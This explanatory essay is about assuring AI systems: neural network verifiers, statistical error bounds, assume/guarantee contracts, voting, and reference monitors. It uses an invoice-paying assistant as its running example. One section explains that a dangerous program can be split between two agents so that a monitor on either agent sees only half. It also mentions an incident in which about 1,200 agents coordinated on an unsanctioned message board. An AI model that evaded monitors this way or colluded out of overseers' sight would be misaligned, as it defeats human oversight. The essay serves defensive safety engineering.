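Two cases were enough here, but each additional neuron that might be on or off can double the number. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers compute tighter bounds than simple ranges do, so they can often avoid most of the splitting, but not always all of it. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve a huge family of other problems quickly, and nobody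 has found a fast method for those in more than fifty years.

The argument turns logical puzzles into networks. For example, a puzzle might include the condition "p or q or not r", where each letter is 1 if true and 0 if false. The expression 1 − ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. With one such neuron per condition, the network can count how many conditions are true, and a few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The count can then reach its maximum exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and some of these puzzles are very hard to solve. This is a milder obstacle than Rice's theorem, because a network of this kind always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A universal verifier exists, but it may take too long to be practical.

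### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the main part of the July 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

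The networks varied enormously, as these five sets of problems show:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice in given situations |
| safeNLP, which sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | Everything in a region around a sentence gets the right class |
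| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | No tiny change to the pixels alters the class of an image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The same |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network here. The vision transformers are a better comparison than that network, since language models are transformers too. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the team who proposed these problems deliberately made the models narrow and shallow, with two or three layers compared with GPT-3's 96. The team also replaced one standard component to make verification easier. A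 language model feeds each word it writes back into itself, so a verifier would have to analyse at least 200 passes through the model for a 200-word email. Work on larger models has started. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, which, judging by its title, works towards verifying large GPT models.

The competition's language problems show that the proofs are far from covering text. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network with one layer of 128 neurons sorts the lists into classes. One of the two versions is meant to recognise when a person asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated many paraphrases of each sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and asked the verifiers to prove that the second network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only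 this second network. If somebody asks the question in an unusual way, the language model may produce a list outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

Proofs about images have a different weakness. They usually show that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer, but not that the answer is correct, because nobody knows how to define formally what makes an image show a 4. Suppose the invoice reader used a small network to read digits, and a verifier proved this property for the photograph in which the network misread £480 as £4,800. The firm would then know that the network makes the same mistake on every slightly lighter or darker copy.

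Even this limited property is hard to guarantee. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that one competitor trained to be easy to verify. One of them correctly sorted 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs into ten classes. For 66 per cent of the photographs, the winning tool could prove that the classifier was right and would stay right if every colour value shifted by up to 2/255 of its range. A classifier trained for shifts four times as large was right on only 57 per cent of the photographs, and the proofs covered 35 per cent. Across six such classifiers, the tool failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of the problems.

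Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong result or missing counterexample from the winning tool, 94 from one of the better tools, and 955 from a newcomer, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug for part of its poor showing. For this reason the organisers include problems to which they already know the answer, and in the longer term they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, vibecheck, would be a good candidate for such a check because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems without a recorded mistake. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and not on another.

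These tools are more useful when a module's inputs are quantities that people understand, as in ACAS Xu. Its five inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could write rules about them. One rule concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The designers of a modular system can deliberately create modules like this. Suppose the firm added a small network that scored the risk of fraud from five numbers, such as the amount and the age of the supplier's account. A verifier could try to prove that raising the amount, with everything else the same, never lowers the score, though the reader would still have to supply the right amount. The 2026 competition included 50 proof problems of this general kind, based on the ACAS Xu networks.

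### Proofs that use an explanation

General-purpose verifiers treat a network as a mass of numbers. If researchers understood how the network worked, they might be able to write a much shorter proof, just as the proof about the payment module is short because we know why the module keeps to the limit. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedures a trained network has learned.)

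Researchers have worked out guaranteed accuracies for very small transformers, with a single layer, that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input would give its exact accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 this takes nearly 17 million runs, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. If a researcher understands that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output, she can check those two steps separately, over far fewer combinations, and calculate a minimum accuracy that the model is certain to reach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's parameters and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A wrong or incomplete explanation gives a poor bound, so the method also tests explanations.

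Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. The main obstacle they identified is what they called compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every number in the network, and the proof has to assume that the errors from the unexplained parts all add up, even though in a real run they would mostly cancel out. These errors accumulate even in a toy model, and it is hard to see how a model with billions of parameters would avoid them. The team suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates that hold in typical cases, which would be a weaker guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* names two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, but treats the method mainly as a way to judge explanations rather than to certify models.

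### Counting errors

So the firm has to rely on statistics for the invoice reader. Even some tools in the verification competition do this when a network is too large. NNV, for example, can switch to a method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

If the reader gets a proportion p of invoices wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it makes none, the firm can reject any value of p that would have given this result less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value it can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is why 3,000 correct invoices are enough for a bound of 0.1 per cent. If the reader makes one mistake in 3,000 invoices, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent.

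The bound holds only if the test invoices are independent draws from the ones the reader will process. If 2,000 of the 3,000 come from one supplier who always uses the same template, the sample provides much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent invoices would. If the developers fix the reader after a mistake, they have to test it on new invoices, because the fix may work only on the old ones. A new version of the language model also has to be tested from scratch. The bound doesn't cover invoices that a fraudster has designed to fool the reader.

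The number of invoices needed grows quickly as the target error rate falls. If the firm handles forty invoices on each of 250 working days, it gets 10,000 a year. It could collect 3,000 in less than four months, but an error rate of 0.1 per cent would still allow ten misread invoices a year. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the firm would need about three million invoices without a mistake, which would take 300 years to collect. A computer could read that many in a few days, but somebody would have to know the right answer for each. The developers could generate artificial invoices from known amounts, but the bound would then apply only to artificial invoices, which may lack the coffee stains and other flaws of real ones.

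Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their work began with the requirement that some systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same calculation, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for some time without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. On that evidence alone, after 3,000 correct invoices, the chance of a mistake in the next 3,000 is about even.

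They considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the way reliability improves as developers remove faults. Each source helps a little, but they judged that no combination came close to showing that complex software meets such extreme requirements. The requirements for one module of an invoice assistant are far less extreme. An owner who can accept ten misread invoices a year can get the evidence she needs in a few months.

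The query writer is harder to measure, because the firm can't count errors until it has decided what an error is. A few lines of code can check whether an email contains a bank account number, but a person has to judge whether it is rude or promises the supplier something the firm never agreed to. If two bookkeepers disagree about one email in twenty, a claimed error rate of 0.1 per cent means very little.

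## When do guarantees about the modules add up to one about the whole system?

Suppose the firm's developers have proved that the matching code meets its specification, and have found in tests that the reader gets the amount right on 99 per cent of invoices. Neither result establishes whether the assistant pays suppliers what the owner owes them, which is what she wants to know. At 10,000 invoices a year, the reader will enter about 100 wrong amounts, and the firm will pay any that fit a purchase order, as with the repair company's £4,800.

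Whoever wrote the matching code's specification assumed the amounts on the form would be right. Engineers try to avoid this problem by writing down the assumptions each module depends on.

### Contracts

A contract is a pair of statements (A, G), where A is what a module assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and G is what it guarantees if A holds. The module meets its contract if, in every possible run, A is false or G is true. So if A is false, the module can do anything without breaking its contract.

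Suppose two modules work one after the other and have the contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). A designer wants the pair to guarantee G wherever A holds. She has to check three things:

1. A implies A₁.
2. A and G₁ together imply A₂.
3. A, G₁ and G₂ together imply G.

If all three are true and both modules meet their contracts, G holds whenever A does. When A holds, the first module's assumption holds, so G₁ is true. That makes the second module's assumption true, so G₂ is true, and G follows. The same reasoning works for longer chains. She can do these checks using only the statements, without looking at the code or the networks. If she later replaces a module with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, she doesn't have to re-examine the others.

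The developers of the invoice assistant might start with these contracts:

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The invoice is legible | The form shows the amount on the invoice |
| Matching code | The form shows the amount on the invoice | It reports a match only if the purchase order covers the amount on the invoice |

For the second check, the reader's guarantee is word for word what the matching code assumes. But the reader fails to meet that guarantee on one invoice in a hundred, and the matching code's contract gives the firm no guarantee about those invoices.

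The developers could give the matching code a contract that it can always satisfy. The contract would assume only that the form is in the right format, and guarantee that the code reports a match only if the order covers the amount *on the form*. Then the firm never pays more than it ordered, even if the reader misreads the invoice. If the repair company's invoice is for £480 and the open order is for £5,000, the firm can overpay by at most £4,520. The owner would probably like a stronger guarantee, but that would depend on the reader and so hold only with some probability.

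Writing good assumptions is harder than it looks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars and drones, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say the interface between a learned module and ordinary code should specify more than a format. It should also give the units, how long the information stays valid, how certain the module is, and what it outputs when it can't tell. The invoice form, for instance, has no currency field, so if a supplier bills €480, the matching code will treat the figure as pounds. With an "unknown" option, the invoice reader could guarantee that each amount is either right or marked as unknown. That guarantee would presumably hold more often than a guarantee that every amount is right.

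Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the developers let the reader consult the purchase orders when a digit is blurred, and let the matching code deduct each invoice from its order. The reader now enters the right amounts if the order records are right, and the matching code keeps the records right if the amounts are right. If the amounts and the records are both wrong, both assumptions are false and both modules have still met their contracts, so the contracts alone don't guarantee that the amounts and records are right.

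The usual solution is to order the guarantees in time. Suppose the records are correct when the firm switches the assistant on. If they are correct before an invoice arrives, the reader enters its amount correctly, and the matching code then leaves the records correct for the next invoice. By induction, the records stay correct. The proof about the payment module's running total works the same way. However, a single misreading breaks the induction, and the wrong record may then contribute to the reader misreading the next invoice.

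This method works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but not for guarantees that something good eventually happens. Suppose the query writer answers every message from a supplier, and a supplier's assistant answers every message from a customer. Both guarantees hold even if neither ever writes to the other, so they don't ensure that the two will ever communicate.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

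Two recent papers prove that connecting modules that are each certified as safe doesn't, in general, guarantee a safe system. If it did, we could certify each module separately, which would be much less work.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes each agent by its abilities and adds rules for which abilities together produce another. In his counterexample, one agent has ability *a*, another has ability *b*, and *a* and *b* together produce a forbidden ability, *c*. Each agent passes a safety check because it cannot reach *c* alone, but the pair can reach it.

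For example, suppose one agent can add suppliers to a firm's register and another can pay any supplier on it. Neither alone can send money to someone who isn't already on the register, but together they can. This is why accountants give the two jobs to different people. That precaution assumes neither person simply does what the other asks. If two agents act on each other's messages, they are in effect a single agent with both permissions.

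Spera notes that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The phenomenon depends on a rule with an "and" in it, meaning one that requires two or more abilities together. If every ability led to others on its own, a pair of agents could reach only what one of them could already reach alone. Spera found dependencies with an "and" in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools. Such dependencies are therefore probably common in practice, but the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

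A designer can check a particular group of agents by pooling their abilities, applying the rules until nothing new appears, and seeing whether the result includes anything forbidden. Spera's algorithm, for which he has a provisional patent, does this in time roughly proportional to the size of the list of rules. He also claims to prove that recognising a *minimal* unsafe set, one that becomes safe if any single ability is removed, is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large sets. That appears to be a mistake, because one can test whether a set is minimal by running his own fast algorithm on it, and then again with each ability left out in turn.

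The method has two limits that matter more. The pooled list will be only as complete as the developers' lists of what each language model can do. And in Spera's model, adding an ability never takes another away, so the model can't directly represent a module whose job is to block the others.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no test of individual agents, however thorough, can give the right answer for every pair if two agents count as safe together whenever both pass. They imagine a sender and a receiver for every number, all harmless on their own. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives 1, and otherwise stops.

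Sender 1 is harmless with receiver 2, and sender 2 is harmless with receiver 1, so a test that checks each module separately and gets every pair right has to pass all four. But sender 1 and receiver 1 together run the dangerous program, so the test gets that pair wrong.

This argument rules out a test that accepts every safe pair and rejects every unsafe one, but not a stricter test that fails any agent that would run the dangerous program in response to even one message. That test would reject every receiver, including many that would never have been paired with a sender that triggers the program, but no two agents that passed it would ever run the program.

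Even the stricter test has a gap, because Franco and Gershenson show that a dangerous program can be split into two programs that are each harmless. One agent runs the first part and sends the result to another agent, which runs the second. A monitor attached to either agent covers only half of the program. They accept that a monitor reading everything every agent receives would cover both halves, but point out that the agents may belong to different companies. One could also, in principle, check a finite group of agents by simulating them all together, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Four agents with a thousand possible states each have a trillion joint states.

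Franco and Gershenson see a resemblance to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They suggest that the behaviour spread between agents through the messages, like an infection. This is an analogy, and nobody had shown beforehand that each agent was safe on its own.

### Starting from a rule for the whole

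Both proofs show that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. They don't apply to contracts that a designer derives from a rule for the whole system, because those contracts also cover what each part needs from its neighbours. For example, Receiver 1's contract would assume that it never gets the number 1. Sender 1 doesn't guarantee this, so the second of the designer's three checks would fail, and she would know not to connect them.

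For the agents that register and pay suppliers, the rule might be that money goes only to suppliers the owner has approved. The designer then asks what each agent must guarantee for the rule to hold, and doesn't have to ask whether either agent is "safe". The paying agent must pay only suppliers on the register, and the registering agent must add only suppliers the owner has approved. If she leaves out the approval requirement, the third check fails, because the two guarantees no longer imply the rule.

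Contract methods work best for a fixed design. Spera points out that they check a given combination of modules against a property chosen in advance, whereas he wants to know everything a growing collection of agents might come to do. Contract methods suit the invoice assistant because it has four modules and its owner can state what she is afraid of. In an open market where new agents arrive every day, somebody would have to repeat the checks for each arrival.

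In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) derive contracts automatically from a team's task. In their running example, three chess pieces have to press coloured plates to open the gates of a maze so that the king can reach a throne. The designer draws the task as a diagram of stages, with an event leading from each stage to the next, and sets the team's required probability of success. An algorithm splits the diagram into small contracts, each with its own time limit and required probability of success. It treats each occurrence of an event separately, so although the yellow plate has to be pressed twice, the knight can press it the first time and the rook the second.

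The system then assigns the contracts to agents, trains the agents, and measures how well they do. If an agent falls short, the system can give its contract to another agent or divide the required reliability differently among the contracts. In three test environments, with five training runs in each, the teams succeeded in every final trial. The method assumes that an agent with nothing to do can stay out of the others' way. This is easy to arrange in a maze where pieces can share a square, but harder in an office, where an idle program may still be holding a file open.

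### Adding up small failures

The reader meets its contract only 99 per cent of the time, so the firm also needs to know how probabilities combine. Suppose each of four modules does its job on 99 per cent of invoices, and an invoice is processed correctly only if all four do their jobs. If the failures are independent, all four succeed with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1 per cent.

Even without assuming independence, the firm can add up the modules' failure rates. At most 4 per cent of invoices go wrong, which happens when the four modules fail on four different sets of invoices. Assuming independence lowers that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Correlated failures would lower it further, to 1 per cent if all the modules failed on the same invoices.

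There is also an exact formula that doesn't assume independence. The firm multiplies the reader's success rate by the matching code's success rate on the invoices that the reader got right, and continues in the same way down the chain. But testers have to measure each module on the invoices that every earlier module got right. The reader mostly gets the clean invoices right, so a tester who typed up correct forms for a random sample of invoices might measure a different success rate for the matching code.

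Each of these rates comes from a sample, so it also has a confidence level, and combining results lowers that confidence. If four bounds each hold with 95 per cent confidence, the firm can be only about 81 per cent confident that all four hold, assuming the tests were independent, or 80 per cent if they weren't.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and assumptions into one bound for the whole system, and lists the evidence behind that bound. The main case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car from getting too close to the one in front. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings.

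The case study assumes that the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser's manufacturer does the same when there is no rain or snow. The camera, which relies on machine learning, has no guarantee. But if the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, say, the middle of the three readings is too. The camera's reading can be the middle one only if it lies between the other two or equals one of them, and then it is also accurate to within a metre. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove that the distance is accurate whenever both manufacturers' conditions hold, which they did in 35 per cent of the situations in their model. They ran all their simulated tests on the other 65 per cent.

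After eight hours of testing, the divided method showed with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of situations. Testing the system as a single unit for the same time gave a bound of 91.55 per cent, which the divided method passed within 15 minutes. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proofs covered 53 per cent of the situations. The bound after eight hours was 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for ordinary testing. The proofs for the braking system took a long time to write by hand, but Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

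The study shows that splitting up a system can yield more from the same tests, but a 94.59 per cent bound is not enough to justify buying a car. The result also depends on several assumptions. Vin and colleagues assumed that the sensor guarantees hold and that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99 per cent of the time. They also required the separate pieces of evidence to be independent. They ran all of the tests in simulation and left the difference between simulation and real roads to future work.

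In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) think the same method could work for agents built on language models. In their example, a carer asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if anyone needs it, and not disturb residents who are resting. One layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules. A second uses the sensors to check that the robot is in conditions for which it has been certified, and cancels the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls the robot's movements, for example by limiting the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

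Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the robot is safe with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, by the same adding-up rule. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. That is a good reason not to make every check at the start, but it is less clear that every agent needs exactly these three layers, since the invoice assistant, for example, has no arm to control.

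This position paper illustrates its bounds with estimates rather than measurements, and Bensalem and colleagues explain why good measurements would be hard to get. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so a run of a thousand steps isn't a thousand independent samples. Developers who switch to a new language model can keep the contracts but not the measurements. Several layers may also use the same language model and all fail at once. This doesn't invalidate the bound, which already allows for the worst arrangement of failures, but it may make the bound too pessimistic to be useful.

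The adding-up rule guarantees nothing once a chain is long enough. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the failure rates add up to 100 per cent, so the chain could fail every time. Even if the failures are independent, all hundred steps succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

### A million steps without a mistake

Developers can make each step more reliable by asking a model several times and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would have practically no chance of finishing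 without a mistake (less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰).

Meyerson and colleagues asked a language model for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, but not the rest of the history. They repeated each request until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes, k. They threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since such answers often contain other errors.

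The effect of k is easiest to work out if there are only two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability 0.99. Any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead contains k more wrong votes than right ones. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead, and this sequence is (0.99/0.01)ᵏ, or 99ᵏ, times as likely. Every sequence that ends with the wrong answer winning can be paired in this way with one that ends with the right answer winning, so the right answer is 99ᵏ times as likely to win. The step therefore fails with probability about 1/99ᵏ.

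| Required lead | Chance that one step fails | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | About 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34 per cent |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99 per cent |

This takes surprisingly few votes. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time on each move, a required lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average, and raising the lead by one makes failures 99 times rarer. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used was more accurate than that, so a lead of three was enough, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake. With a lead of three, a model that was 99.8 per cent accurate on each move would complete the puzzle about 99 per cent of the time.

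These figures assume that every vote on every step has the same 99 per cent chance of being right, whatever the other votes were. An average of 99 per cent isn't enough. Suppose a model is nearly perfect on most steps but right only 40 per cent of the time on a few hard ones, where it otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A vote with a required lead of four then raises the error rate on those steps from 60 to 84 per cent. The Towers of Hanoi has few such steps because its moves are much alike, but invoices can have more of them. If a smudge after "£480" looks like a zero, the reader may enter £4,800 every time, and the votes will all agree on the wrong amount.

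### Do different systems make different mistakes?

The obvious answer is to take the votes from different models. Software engineers had a similar idea decades ago. Several teams would each write their own version of a program, and the system would use the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

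In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and most of the others were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than independence would predict, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption.

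Modules built by separate teams can have correlated failures even if the teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two invoice readers from different companies never make a mistake on a clean invoice, but each misreads half of the blurred ones, which make up 2 per cent of all invoices. Each reader has an error rate of 1 per cent. If their errors were independent across all invoices, both would be wrong on 1 invoice in 10,000. But even if their errors are independent only among the blurred invoices, both will be wrong on a quarter of those, which is 50 in every 10,000 invoices overall.

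Language models have more in common than the students did, because they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, as did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

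If that 60 per cent applied to the two invoice readers, both forms would show the same wrong amount for 30 of the 50 invoices that both misread, and comparing the forms would not catch those errors. The true figure could be much lower, because an amount can be wrong in far more than three ways, or higher, because a smudge leads every reader to the same mistake. The firm would have to measure it. A second reader would still reduce the undetected errors from 100 invoices a year to about 30, but someone who assumed the readers' errors were independent would have promised the owner at most one.

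Shared failures make the whole system fail less often when every module in a chain has to succeed, but they are dangerous when one module is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

### Which steps can developers vote on?

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. Every step has a single right answer, and a program can compare answers character by character. The position and the previous move give the model all the information it needs. The prompt included the strategy, so it didn't have to be put to a vote. No disk moved until the vote was over, so a wrong answer did no harm unless it won.

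A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle perfectly, with no voting. The experiment provides evidence about controlling errors over a very long task, but little evidence about tasks for which developers need a language model. Many steps are easy to vote on because their rules are clear, and in those cases it is usually better to write the rules as code.

Reading invoices is one of the exceptions. It needs a language model, but each invoice has one right amount, so any two correct forms will show the same figure. The developers could ask several models to read each invoice, perhaps giving some the photograph and others its extracted text, so that one smudge is less likely to mislead them all. If no amount leads by enough votes, the invoice can go to the bookkeeper. The firm would still have to test the whole system on real invoices, because the accuracy of a vote depends on how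 often the models are wrong on the same invoice.

Voting works poorly for the query writer's emails. Two good emails to the same supplier will have different wording, so a program that counts identical answers would find a different winner every time. Another language model could judge whether two emails mean the same thing, but then the result would also depend on that model's errors. The developers could instead break the work into smaller decisions, such as whether the problem is the price, the quantity or a missing order number, and vote on those. Ordinary code would then put the answer into a letter that the owner has already approved. The query writer would lose most of its freedom to choose its words, and the firm would lose its best chance of replying tactfully to a supplier whose complaint fits none of the categories.

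## How can ordinary code limit what the system does?

The firm can only estimate how often the invoice reader is wrong, but it can prove much more about the payments, because money leaves the account only when the payment module instructs the bank. The developers can prove that the reference monitor, the small program between the language models and the bank, never breaks the owner's rules, without proving anything about either model.

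*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Anderson (1972). The paper describes a monitor that works out the consequences of each proposed action before checking the rules. When the monitor blocks an action, it returns a reason so that the agent can try something else.

A reference monitor must meet three classical conditions, which *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies to agents. Every action must pass through it, so in the firm only the monitor may have the bank password. Nothing else may alter it, so the language models run as separate programs that can't edit its code, its running total or the register of payees. And it must be small enough for people to verify, so it can be a few lines of code but not a language model.

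These conditions are easiest to meet when every action is a structured request, such as an instruction to pay a certain payee a certain amount. An agent that types commands into a computer's terminal is harder to monitor, because one short command can start a script that changes hundreds of files. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that runs such commands in a temporary layer, works out what they did, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits everything the agent has done so far. Its developers verified the policy engine in Lean, but that verification doesn't cover the separate component that works out what each command did. The firm couldn't use this method for payments, because nobody can try out a bank transfer and then discard it.

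### Proving the payment limit

The monitor for the invoice assistant needs only a few lines:

```
pay(payee, amount):
    take the lock
    if today is later than day:
        day = today
        total = 0
    if payee is on the register
       and amount > 0
       and total + amount <= 5000:
            total = total + amount
            save day and total
            instruct the bank to pay
    release the lock
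```

The lock makes the monitor handle one request at a time. Let T be the total it has recorded for the day, and S the amount it has instructed the bank to pay under that day's approvals. The claim is that S ≤ T ≤ 5,000 at every moment.

S and T both start the day at zero. If the monitor refuses a payment, neither changes. If it approves a payment of £a, it first raises T to T + a, which it has just checked is at most 5,000. S has not changed yet, so it is no larger than the new total. Then the monitor instructs the bank, which raises S to S + a, and S + a ≤ T + a because S was at most T. The claim therefore holds after every step, and S never exceeds £5,000. Requiring the amount to be above zero closes the gap that credit notes left in the simpler version, because T can no longer fall during the day.

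The lock is needed because two invoices for £3,000 may arrive together. Without it, two copies of the code could each read a total of zero, find that £3,000 is within the limit, and pay, so £6,000 would leave the account. Testers could easily miss this fault, because it may appear only when two requests arrive within a few thousandths of a second. To prevent it, the code has to check the limit and commit the money in one indivisible step. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor with a verified core, assumes in its formal results that calls come one at a time, so whoever installs the monitor has to make sure they do.

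The order of the lines matters too. If the computer crashes after saving the total but before instructing the bank, the total includes a payment that never went out, so the firm may pay less that day than its limit allows, but not more. If the monitor instructed the bank first, a crash could leave a payment unrecorded. *Agenra* likewise counts an approved attempt against the quota, even if nobody knows whether it succeeded.

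The proof covers the instructions the monitor sends to the bank, but the owner cares about the payments the bank makes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works through a similar ledger and sets out what connects the two. The bank must never take more than the monitor instructed. If it adds a £15 fee, the monitor has to count the fee. If the bank's reply gets lost and the monitor resends the instruction, both copies need the same identifier and the bank has to recognise it. Otherwise, the supplier gets two payments while the total counts one. If the monitor approves £5,000 just before midnight and the bank processes it just after, the bank statement could show £10,000 on the second day once another £5,000 goes through.

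With all this in place, the monitor will still pay the repair company £4,800 instead of £480. The limit bounds the damage only loosely. Over 250 working days, the assistant could send £1.25 million to the wrong registered suppliers without breaking either rule.

The firm could add a rule about plausible amounts. *ConfGuard* (2026) does something similar for agents that plan machine maintenance. It blocks values that are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine, and can run alongside a monitor that checks where values came from. A rule that stopped any invoice for more than five times a supplier's usual amount would catch the £4,800, but it would miss a misreading of £480 as £490 and hold up a genuine bill for a new boiler. Rules about amounts also don't help if the register lists the wrong bank account, and a monitor can't catch errors that no rule covers.

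### Keeping a safe state within reach

The payment monitor can always keep to the limit by refusing a payment, but a controller driving a car on a motorway can't keep the car safe by doing nothing. Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture for such machines in the 1990s. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified backup controller when the machine is about to leave the safe region.

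The decision module has to switch to the backup while the machine's state is still recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting from there, keeps the machine within its limits from then on. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the backup is to brake, which slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 41 metres from the wall it could still stop, but suppose the decision module checks only every tenth of a second and the complex controller might be accelerating by 3 metres per second every second. By the next check, the wall could be 39 metres away and the car would need 41 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the brakes at about 43 metres, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

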